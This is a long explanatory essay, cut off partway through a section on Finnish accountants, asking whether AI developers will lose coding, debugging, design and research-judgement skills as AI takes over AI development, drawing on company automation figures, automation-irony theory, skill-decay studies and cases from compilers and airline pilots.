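# Will AI developers lose their programming and design skills as AI designs better AI?

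## What AI developers do, and how much of it AI now does

AI developers at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write the software that trains models, run experiments on those models and decide what to try next. Until a few years ago they did nearly all of this work by hand. Since 2025 they have given a growing share of it to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps, unlike earlier chat assistants, which only answered questions. This raises the question of whether developers will keep their ability to program, debug and design AI, and whether newcomers will ever acquire it. A decline in human skill caused by automation is called deskilling.

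### One change to a training recipe

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it predicts text, and after each portion an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Developers choose the recipe in advance: which texts to use, in what proportions, how large the adjustments are, and how long training runs. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would get better at mathematics if worked solutions made up a tenth of its training text instead of a twentieth.

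The researcher first has to argue that this idea deserves computing time, because dozens of others need the same chips. The researcher then designs a test that compares two small models, alike except for the mix of texts they are trained on. Raising the share of worked solutions means lowering the share of something else, and taking out computer code might hurt mathematics more than the solutions help. Two runs can also differ by chance, so each version needs several repeats from different random starting points. Someone writes the code that draws texts in the new proportions. Someone also has to fit the job to the company's machines by deciding how the data reaches hundreds of processors, where the run saves its progress and how it restarts when a processor fails.

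Suppose that halfway through, one model's errors drop sharply, which looks like success. An engineer reads the loading code and finds that after a restart it gave the model the same texts again, so the model was partly repeating what it had memorized. The team fixes the fault and runs everything again, and now the new mix scores two points higher on a mathematics test. That gain might not be real, because some of the test problems may have been among the worked solutions. It may also disappear in a model a hundred times larger. The researcher has to decide whether to scale up, check further or drop the idea, and a bad decision can waste weeks on a large cluster.

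This work takes five skills. *Writing code* was needed to make the program that draws the texts, and *reading and debugging code* to find the repeated ones. *Designing systems* meant deciding how data moves and how runs restart. *Designing experiments* meant planning the matched pair and the repeats. *Research judgement* is the ability to choose problems and experiments, to know which results to trust and to see when an approach is failing. It was needed to choose the idea and later to doubt the two points.

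Job titles match these divisions only loosely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes research scientists as the people who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprises, and research engineers as the people who implement, monitor and repair, though the roles overlap a good deal. Much of the skill involved is hard to write down. For instance, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that overseeing a large training run involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

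### Recursive self-improvement

An AI system with all five skills could build a better AI system, which could build a better one again. This is recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it needs no human work. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Toner et al.).

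No company claims that its AI can build the next model without people. *When AI builds itself*, an essay with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "We are not there yet." People still build each model, with increasing help from the previous one. Some participants in the workshop expected automation to reach very high levels, while others expected it to plateau much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

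### How much of the work AI does

AI now does more of the coding than of any other part of AI developers' work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines reaching production that the company's records trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share a little, because the total includes auto-generated lines written by neither Claude nor a person. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

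Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a newer figure from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Nor does the filing specify how much of the code goes into production without human edits. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics. For Google, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from its parent company, Alphabet, that AI generated 50% of new code. The percentages can't be used to rank the companies because "new code" and "merged lines" are different denominators.

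The volume of code has risen even faster than AI's share of it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Business Standard reports that the filing puts the third-quarter volume per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, but the company may also have counted differently, using the average engineer instead of the typical one and "volume of code contributed" instead of merged lines.

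Evidence on the other four skills is thinner, and most of it comes from the same Anthropic essay. On debugging, the company describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. This is only one incident, and companies pick their best examples to publish. According to a broader retrospective check, an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site.

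System design is the hardest of the five to measure. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results, and "open-ended" covers debugging as well as design. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on whether a person can build on Claude's code. Many of them thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay.

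Anthropic had Claude-powered agents experiment on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Problems with a clear score are also the easiest kind to hand over to AI, but in the training-recipe example the score was in doubt.

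To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results are easy to misread, because the human was known to have gone astray in every case. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the models have become useful for spotting wrong turns, but they are some way from being able to choose the direction of research. Anthropic still sees a human advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

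*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic applied this scale to its own work records, including Slack messages, and placed 26% of its AI development at level 4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

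The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is looser than the scale allows, because at level 4 a person still has to be able to tell when the work is going wrong. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and in this case Anthropic rated itself. There is also a lot of activity to supervise. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and Infobae reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. That is between five and six agents per employee, including sales staff.

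OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Toner and colleagues. It has since claimed to be "making strong progress" towards that goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the claim is too vague for outsiders to measure.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

A company can automate much of its work without moving much faster, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

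That answer was soon outdated. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to The Indian Express, METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives AI's share as about 80%.

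The best estimate is just short of a doubling, and the interval extends well above and below it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold. Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to settle the question. The evidence that scores grew is fairly solid, but outsiders largely have to take METR's word for how much of that growth is due to AI.

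Another figure in the assessment relates more directly to skill. Staff with access to the strongest internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That is hard to reconcile with twofold progress. One reason for the gap is that people overestimate such gains, as Anthropic says of an earlier poll of its own. Another is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole, and Anthropic names human code review as one of its new bottlenecks.

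### Three outcomes that look alike

Anthropic quotes an employee who had gone about five months without writing any code. This shows that the employee had stopped practicing, but not whether they could still do the work. The percentages above don't show this either, since the people working on a codebase that is 90% AI-written could have very different levels of skill.

The first is skill decay, in which a skill a person already has weakens through disuse. To show it, a researcher would test developers without AI before and after a long period of delegating work to AI, and compare them with colleagues who kept coding by hand. A poor score on the first day back proves little because a week of practice might restore the skill, so the researcher would need to test them again after they practice.

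Beginners cannot lose skills they do not yet have, but skill formation fails when a tool does the work that would have taught the skill. Testing experienced developers will not detect this. Clear evidence would come from randomly assigning learners to work with or without AI, then testing both groups without it.

The remaining possibility is that developers keep the skill but their work no longer requires it, which would be harmless. Few programmers today write machine code, and some observers whom Toner and colleagues describe see AI tools as a similar step. In this case, developers would still do well on unaided tests while spending less and less time on the task. Defects in production would not increase, and recovery from failed runs would not slow down. But the need for a skill can stay hidden for a long time and then suddenly become clear when something goes wrong, which engineers already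 worry about. It may also appear first in what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets.

The answer may differ across the five skills. If Claude writes nearly all the code and human review limits how fast work gets done, a company could let its engineers get worse at writing code with little harm, but it could still be in trouble if they got worse at reading it.

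## Theory: why automation might erode skill, and why it might not

Engineers who no longer write code still have to check the code that agents write. According to an old argument, this arrangement erodes the skill it depends on, because people learn to check work by doing it. The argument comes from the control rooms of industrial plants, where by the early 1980s computers handled routine operation and people stayed on in case something went wrong.

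### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people would expect.

In this argument, the designer regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, which can be an arbitrary set without the easy parts of the job. In practice the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

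Taking over from the computer requires skill, which operators acquired by doing the work the computer now does. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the output swinging around its target. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again, and will then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections. People take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be better than average at that moment.

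Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the process. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

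Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer lacks that feel. An engineer who opens two thousand lines of code that an agent wrote overnight is in a similar position, because even if they read code very well, they took no part in the choices behind it.

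Watching an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until nobody can correct it.

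Even a perfectly attentive operator would have difficulty judging the computer's decisions. The operator cannot check each step in real time and can only ask whether the outcome looks acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is unclear what the operator should judge the outcome by. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

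That last claim is too strong for much of AI development. An engineer who could never have found a bug can often confirm that a fix works by running the program. Engineers can also usually wait a day before merging a change, whereas Bainbridge's operators might have had only minutes to act. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The claim fits research judgement better. Researchers have no quick way to test whether a two-point gain on a small model will survive in a large one, and if an agent's opinion on that is usually better than the researcher's, the researcher has little basis for overruling it.

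There is some experimental support for the link between doing and checking. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged Bainbridge's problems still unresolved after more than three decades. The paper cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. The experiment shows that being involved at the time helps people detect failures, but not that skill decays over the years. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a review of research on AI coding tools, repeats a distinction between accepting AI output without verifying it, becoming less vigilant while monitoring it, and losing the ability to judge it. Any of these can let the same bug through, but only the third is a loss of skill, and more practice at coding might not help with the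 other two.

### Practice, forgetting and relearning

How much a person loses through disuse depends on what we mean by losing a skill. Bjork and Bjork (2011) distinguish two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and it alone determines how well a person performs today. Storage strength is how firmly the person has learned it, and it slows forgetting and speeds relearning. An engineer who returns to coding after five months might fumble the commands of a familiar library on Monday and have them back by Friday, because the commands lost retrieval strength but kept their storage strength.

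In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (2023), the same psychologists say their theory assumes that people never lose storage strength once they have built it up. This assumption would be very hard to test, because a failure to remember might always be a failure of retrieval.

Relearning is easier to measure. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured it in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. If the first learning takes time L and relearning takes time R, the "savings" are (L − R) / L. A score of 1 means the learner forgot nothing, and 0 means starting from scratch. After 24 hours Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.337, so relearning took about two-thirds of the original time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results over intervals of up to 31 days, though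 with a single subject who spent 70 hours on the task.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings do not depend on how well a person first learned the material, provided that memory strength grows steadily with study time. That would make savings a good way to compare developers of different experience if this condition holds for programming, which is uncertain.

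Memorising syllables is very different from debugging a training cluster, so studies of trained skills are more relevant. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Skill loss was close to zero immediately after training and very large after more than a year without use, at about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, although only three results covered intervals that long. People lost more on cognitive tasks such as problem solving and decision making (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). A doctoral thesis on workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also associates greater cognitive demands with greater decay. Both results are a concern for coding and research judgement, which are cognitive skills.

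A larger and newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen months. The skills had a physical component, so these results are an imperfect guide to programming.

A bigger reason to doubt that senior engineers forget this fast is that someone with fifteen years of programming has had far more practice after becoming proficient than any laboratory trainee. In most of the studies that Arthur and colleagues combined, people trained to some standard and then stopped, and 88% of the studies came from laboratories. Earlier reviews identified practice beyond first proficiency as the best protection against decay, but Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this because 83% of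 their results included no information on it. This literature gives no estimate of how much such practice protects senior engineers.

Skills can last well without practice. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a psychologist who spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for unfamiliar symbols. After 22 years without practice, he started again at about the speed of his twelfth session and quickly approached his old best. He had to learn afresh with new symbols, though he still did somewhat better than a complete beginner. He was only one person, co-authored the paper, and had seen the old symbols now and then while writing about them, but his result still counts against the idea that an unused skill simply disappears.

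### Why fixing errors teaches

Beginners have no old skill to fall back on, so how they learn matters more. Early theorists worried that errors made while learning would become entrenched. Metcalfe et al. (2024) report that studies have largely found the opposite, because people usually remember the right answer better after first getting it wrong, as long as they are then corrected.

Debugging gives programmers constant feedback. They guess why a job failed, change something, and find out within minutes if the guess was wrong. They also learn things that nobody set out to teach. An engineer who discovers that a restarted job fed a model the same texts twice learns something about restarts, data loading and suspiciously good results. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) calls this incidental learning, and describes how it disappears when a developer pastes an error message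 into an agent and gets a working fix in seconds. The developer doesn't see the agent's wrong guesses or how it corrected them.

Mehra and colleagues use the term "Knowledge Debt" for the changes that pile up in a codebase without the developer fully understanding them. This becomes a problem when the developer has to work without the agent. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is mainly an argument for a teaching tool they built, and they had not yet run a user study. A randomized coding experiment at Anthropic is a more direct test.

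Learners can also misjudge their own progress. Bjork and Bjork warn that the conditions that raise current performance fastest differ from those that build storage strength, so learners who judge by their current performance tend to choose the worse way to learn. Junior developers may make this mistake because they perform very well with an agent.

### Braverman and the motives of managers

In Bainbridge's account designers erode skill by accident, but the American writer Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, thought managers did it on purpose. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) he argued that an employer who depends on what workers know has to bargain with them over pace and pay. Managers therefore separate planning from execution. They study what skilled workers do, plan the work in an office, and reduce the job to simple steps that lower-paid and more replaceable people can carry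 out. With numerically controlled machine tools, for example, a programmer in an office could prepare the cuts that a machinist used to plan at the machine.

The main reply is that managers want profit more than control, and deskilling often reduces profit. The economist Andrew Friedman pointed out in 1977 that firms often give skilled workers "responsible autonomy" because these workers solve problems that written instructions don't cover. Other critics added that new technology creates skilled jobs as well as destroying them, so the decline of one trade proves little about the workforce as a whole.

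Braverman's motive fits AI companies poorly. Employers have some reason to want to depend less on developers, who are expensive and scarce, but speed alone explains why a company would adopt coding agents, and many developers hand over the work willingly. Developers also end up on the favourable side of his division, because they keep the planning and give away the execution, much as the office did in the machine shop.

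His account does draw attention to where the knowledge goes. Somebody in the factory's planning office had the knowledge taken away from the machinists, but when a coding agent works out how a training job should recover from a failed processor, possibly nobody in the company knows how that recovery works.

### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the same change in working habits affects veterans and beginners. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (what full-time practice eventually gives). Let p be the share of the work that the person does by hand. Suppose that

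change in S per year = 0.1 × p − 0.1 × S.

The first term is learning through practice and the second is forgetting. The model is an illustration and isn't fitted to data, and the value 0.1 is invented. If p stays constant, skill after t years is p + (S₀ − p) × e^(−0.1t), where S₀ is the starting skill, so skill drifts towards p from any starting point.

Now let agents take over 80% of the work, so that p falls from 1 to 0.2.

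| | Start | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, 20% by hand | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Beginner, 20% by hand | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Beginner, all by hand | 0 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

After five years, the veteran's skill has fallen by 0.31, and the beginner's is 0.31 below what full practice would have produced. The veteran still has more than two-thirds of the original skill, but the beginner has only a fifth of what full practice would have produced.

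Failed skill formation therefore shows up much sooner than skill decay. Suppose that reviewing an agent's work takes a skill of at least 0.3, another invented number. A beginner who does everything by hand reaches that level in about three and a half years, but one who does 20% by hand never does, because their skill levels off at 0.2. The veteran stays above 0.3 for almost 21 years. A company would run short of new reviewers long before its old ones became incompetent, and if it judged the risk by its senior staff, it would see very little wrong.

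Changing the invented rate speeds up or slows down everything together but leaves the order the same. At 0.1 a year, a person who stops practising altogether takes nearly seven years to lose half their skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* puts this at roughly six to thirteen months. At a rate of 0.7, which is closer to those findings, the veteran falls to about 0.40 in two years and drops below the reviewing standard in three. The beginner doing everything by hand reaches that standard in about six months.

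The model leaves out two important things, the first of which is fast relearning. According to the equation, the veteran who has slipped to 0.69 would need more than eleven years of full-time practice to return to 0.9. That is far too long, given that one man recovered much of a 22-year-old skill in a few sessions. The model uses one number for skill where Bjork and Bjork use two, so it cannot distinguish a rusty expert from a half-trained novice.

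The model also leaves out what developers learn from supervising an agent. They can read its code, ask why it chose one approach over another, and see more solutions in a week than a colleague could have shown them in a month. Let a be how much an hour of supervising teaches relative to an hour of doing the work. At a = 0.5, the beginner reaches 0.24 after five years instead of 0.08, and the veteran keeps 0.84. At a = 1, nobody loses anything, and above 1, people become better with the agent than they would have by practicing by hand.

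Much of the disagreement about deskilling is in effect about the value of *a*. Bainbridge had a reason to expect it to be low. She cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they process its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they did not have to think about it. Developers may likewise learn little from an agent's fluent explanation. Those who argue with the explanation, or predict the answer before reading it, would presumably learn more, so *a* probably varies more between people than between tools.

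### What recursion adds

In ordinary automation, a machine takes over part of a job and the job then stabilizes, so an operator can retrain for what remains. Recursive self-improvement removes that stability in at least three ways.

First, the tools may improve faster than people can retrain. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its AI development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose a developer sees coding work disappear and spends a year getting good at designing experiments. By the end of that year, agents may design most experiments too.

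The share of work that people keep may also continue to shrink. In the model, this share, p, fell once, to 0.2, and skill had a floor. If p halves every year, there is no floor. A beginner's skill then peaks at about 0.10 after a little over three years and declines, even though the person never stops working in the field. The numbers are still invented, but the rise and fall follows from assuming that p falls towards zero. If p levels off, as some researchers expect, skill has a floor again.

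The designs themselves might become unfamiliar. Somebody designed the control system of Bainbridge's plant and could explain it, but in full recursion, each AI system is designed by the previous one. Old skills would then be less useful even to people who had kept them, much as the psychologist's practice with the old symbols gave him only a general advantage with new ones. Bainbridge proposed requiring the computer to decide by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. That requirement would slow down a company racing its competitors.

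This last effect is a conjecture for now, since people still build every model. Recursion could also help, because a more capable system may teach better and raise a. That would help most while people still have enough of their own work to practise on.

### Moving up to judgement

Optimists reply that people who stop coding practise something more valuable. Farrag describes developers moving from sole author of their code to "editorial supervisor" of machine-written code. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that the goal is for people "to move up the value chain".

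There is a good case that automation could improve AI researchers' judgement. People learn from feedback, and a researcher who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take finds out ten times as often whether a hunch was right. Judgement is also what people can still contribute most. In Anthropic's test of choosing next steps, models rarely beat researchers whose next move was already strong.

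The reply is weaker if judgement depends on lower-level skills. The researcher in the training-recipe example learned to distrust a sudden improvement because an engineer had read the loading code. Somebody who has traced a few such faults knows what they look like, but it is unclear whether reading an agent's summary teaches the same instinct. If it does not, today's senior researchers will still have excellent judgement for years because of debugging they did long ago, but their successors will lack that training. In the same article, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara says that AI makes senior engineers faster but can sabotage younger workers, who benefit from collaborating with experts.

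To learn from an experiment, a researcher has to commit to a prediction, see the result and have time to think about why it came out as it did, so running more experiments does not guarantee more learning. A researcher who approves an agent's ten plans and reads its ten summaries does much less of this.

### Relearning when the need arises

Optimists also argue that a company can let skills lapse and rebuild them if it needs them. The evidence on relearning supports this for people who once had the skill, and suggests that keeping every engineer in constant practice would be wasteful.

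However, somebody still has to notice that the skill is needed again, and noticing may require the skill that has lapsed. Jacob Sherson, also of Aarhus, expects deskilling to be "visible only in hindsight". Relearning also takes time. An engineer facing a failure that is spreading through a cluster, like Bainbridge's operator, has to work with whatever skill is available that day. If the fault can wait, the company can stop the training run and give its people a month to get back into practice. That may be enough for an engineer who debugged clusters by hand for ten years before delegating the work, but a colleague who joined last spring and has always used agents would be learning it for the first time.

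## Evidence from earlier automation and other professions

### Compilers

Programmers have automated one of their core skills before, and most of them never needed it again. In the early 1950s they wrote machine code, the numeric instructions a processor runs, or assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. To add two numbers, a programmer had to know where each was stored in memory, write instructions to load both into the processor and add them, and choose where to store the result. A compiler does this work by translating a line the programmer writes, such as "total = price + tax", into machine instructions.

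IBM released one of the first widely used compilers, for the language Fortran, in 1957. Many programmers doubted that compiled code could run as fast as code written by hand, so the compiler's designers worked hard to make it fast. Most programming eventually moved to compiled languages. Later languages also automated memory management. A programmer working in C must request memory and remember to release it, whereas Java finds unused memory and frees it automatically.

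As a result, few programmers today know how to arrange data in memory by hand or which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Instead, they learned to organise much larger programs and to combine libraries that other people had written. This evidence is historical, not experimental, so we can't use it to measure how much any individual forgot. It does show that an industry can still do very well after a skill becomes rare.

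The old knowledge survives among specialists, such as people who write operating systems, compilers or the fastest routines for AI chips. A small number is enough because everyone uses the same few compilers. Testers have found hundreds of bugs in widely used C compilers by feeding them random programs, but fixing a bug once fixes it for every user. Coding agents write new code for each request, so an expert who checks one team's training job doesn't help the next team with theirs.

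A bigger problem with the argument that AI is only the next step after compilers is that a request to an agent leaves most things open. The definition of a programming language fixes what each line means, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without looking at the machine code. But suppose the researcher in the training-recipe example asks an agent for worked solutions to make up a tenth of the training text. That could mean a tenth of the documents or a tenth of the words, which are different mixes if worked solutions are shorter than the average web page. The request also leaves out what should happen after a restart, which is where the fault in that example arose. The agent has to settle both points, and the code may run without an error message whatever it chooses.

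Farrag adds that the same prompt can produce functionally different code each time, and that gaps in a specification resurface unpredictably when somebody regenerates the code. Farrag takes this from trade publications, so the paper is weak evidence for how often it happens. Randomness is also a smaller difference from a compiler than the need to interpret instructions, because an agent that gave the same answer every time would still have to guess what the researcher meant by "a tenth".

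Compilers and agents also differ in what programmers keep. With a compiler, they keep the source code, which they can read, and treat the machine code as disposable. To fix a bug, they edit the source and recompile. With an agent, a team usually keeps the generated code but not the conversation that led to it. If its engineers can no longer read code, they can't read the one text that determines what the program does.

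Defenders of the comparison can answer that detailed specifications and automatic tests leave an agent much less room to guess. That works well for routine software, where people know the right output. It works less well for a training job, because the person writing the specification has to know that restarts matter. Research judgement has no specification, because nobody knows in advance whether a two-point gain is real.

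### Airline pilots

Pilots are a closer parallel, because they supervise a machine that does work they once did by hand. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and a flight management computer follows the route.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots coped without cockpit automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a simulator, they approached an airport most had never flown to, with a co-pilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

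The pilots could still fly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, turning these aids off made no statistically significant difference to how often the pilots strayed from their course, speed or altitude. With so few pilots, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised.

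| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The first two rows suggest that the others still remembered how the equipment worked. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

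The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many made little progress beyond that. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had working altimeters to compare it with. When a fault made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots carried on until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

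About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The more often their thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have lost the skill by not following the flight whenever the computer was in control. But some pilots may be less attentive than others whatever they fly, and one day in a simulator isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

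A more basic limit is that the study had no earlier test of these pilots from when they still navigated by beacon, and no comparison group of pilots who had kept doing it. Some of the errors may be ones that a pilot in full practice would make at an unfamiliar airport. An older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, did have a baseline. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' manual control had barely declined, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly. The two studies' findings agree, although four months without flying is different from years of supervising a computer.

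Two larger studies suggest that pilots retain manual control less well than this. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 pilots fly a simulator approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest, though none had failed the licence check they took just beforehand. Performance depended on how much the pilots had flown by hand recently, not over their careers. When Ebbatson asked how flying automated aircraft had affected their manual skills, 77% said those skills had deteriorated.

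*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports the same pattern among 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did. Neither study assigned pilots to practise or not, so the better pilots in Ebbatson's sample may have chosen to fly by hand more often. Such self-selection is less of a concern when comparing fleets, because the flight schedule largely determines how often a long-haul pilot lands.

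These results conflict less than they seem. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or by a similarly large margin on course, while the other two studies measured smaller deviations. A pilot could therefore be rusty enough to show it in those studies and still meet Casner's standard. In the navigation test, however, most pilots failed to meet even that looser standard.

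These pilots' long careers are the most worrying detail for developers, because laboratory studies of forgetting left open whether long experience protects experts from losing their skills. In both of the larger pilot studies, long experience protected them less than recent practice did.

### Accountants who lost their software

In the pilot studies, researchers switched off the automation for a few hours, but *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that gave up some automation permanently. In 2015 the company, which has almost 1,000 employees, replaced a specialised accounting program with a general one that left much more of the work to people.

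The old program handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which lose value over time. Finnish companies can write off this loss at one pace in their accounts and another in their tax returns, and then have to reconcile the two. An accountant typed in the details of an asset, and the program worked out both figures and filled in the tax forms. It followed fixed rules, so in this respect it was more like a compiler than a coding agent.

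The program was also very reliable, and the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. They rarely opened the built-in guide to its reasoning. They took in little of their training on tax law changes because they knew the program's maker would update it anyway.
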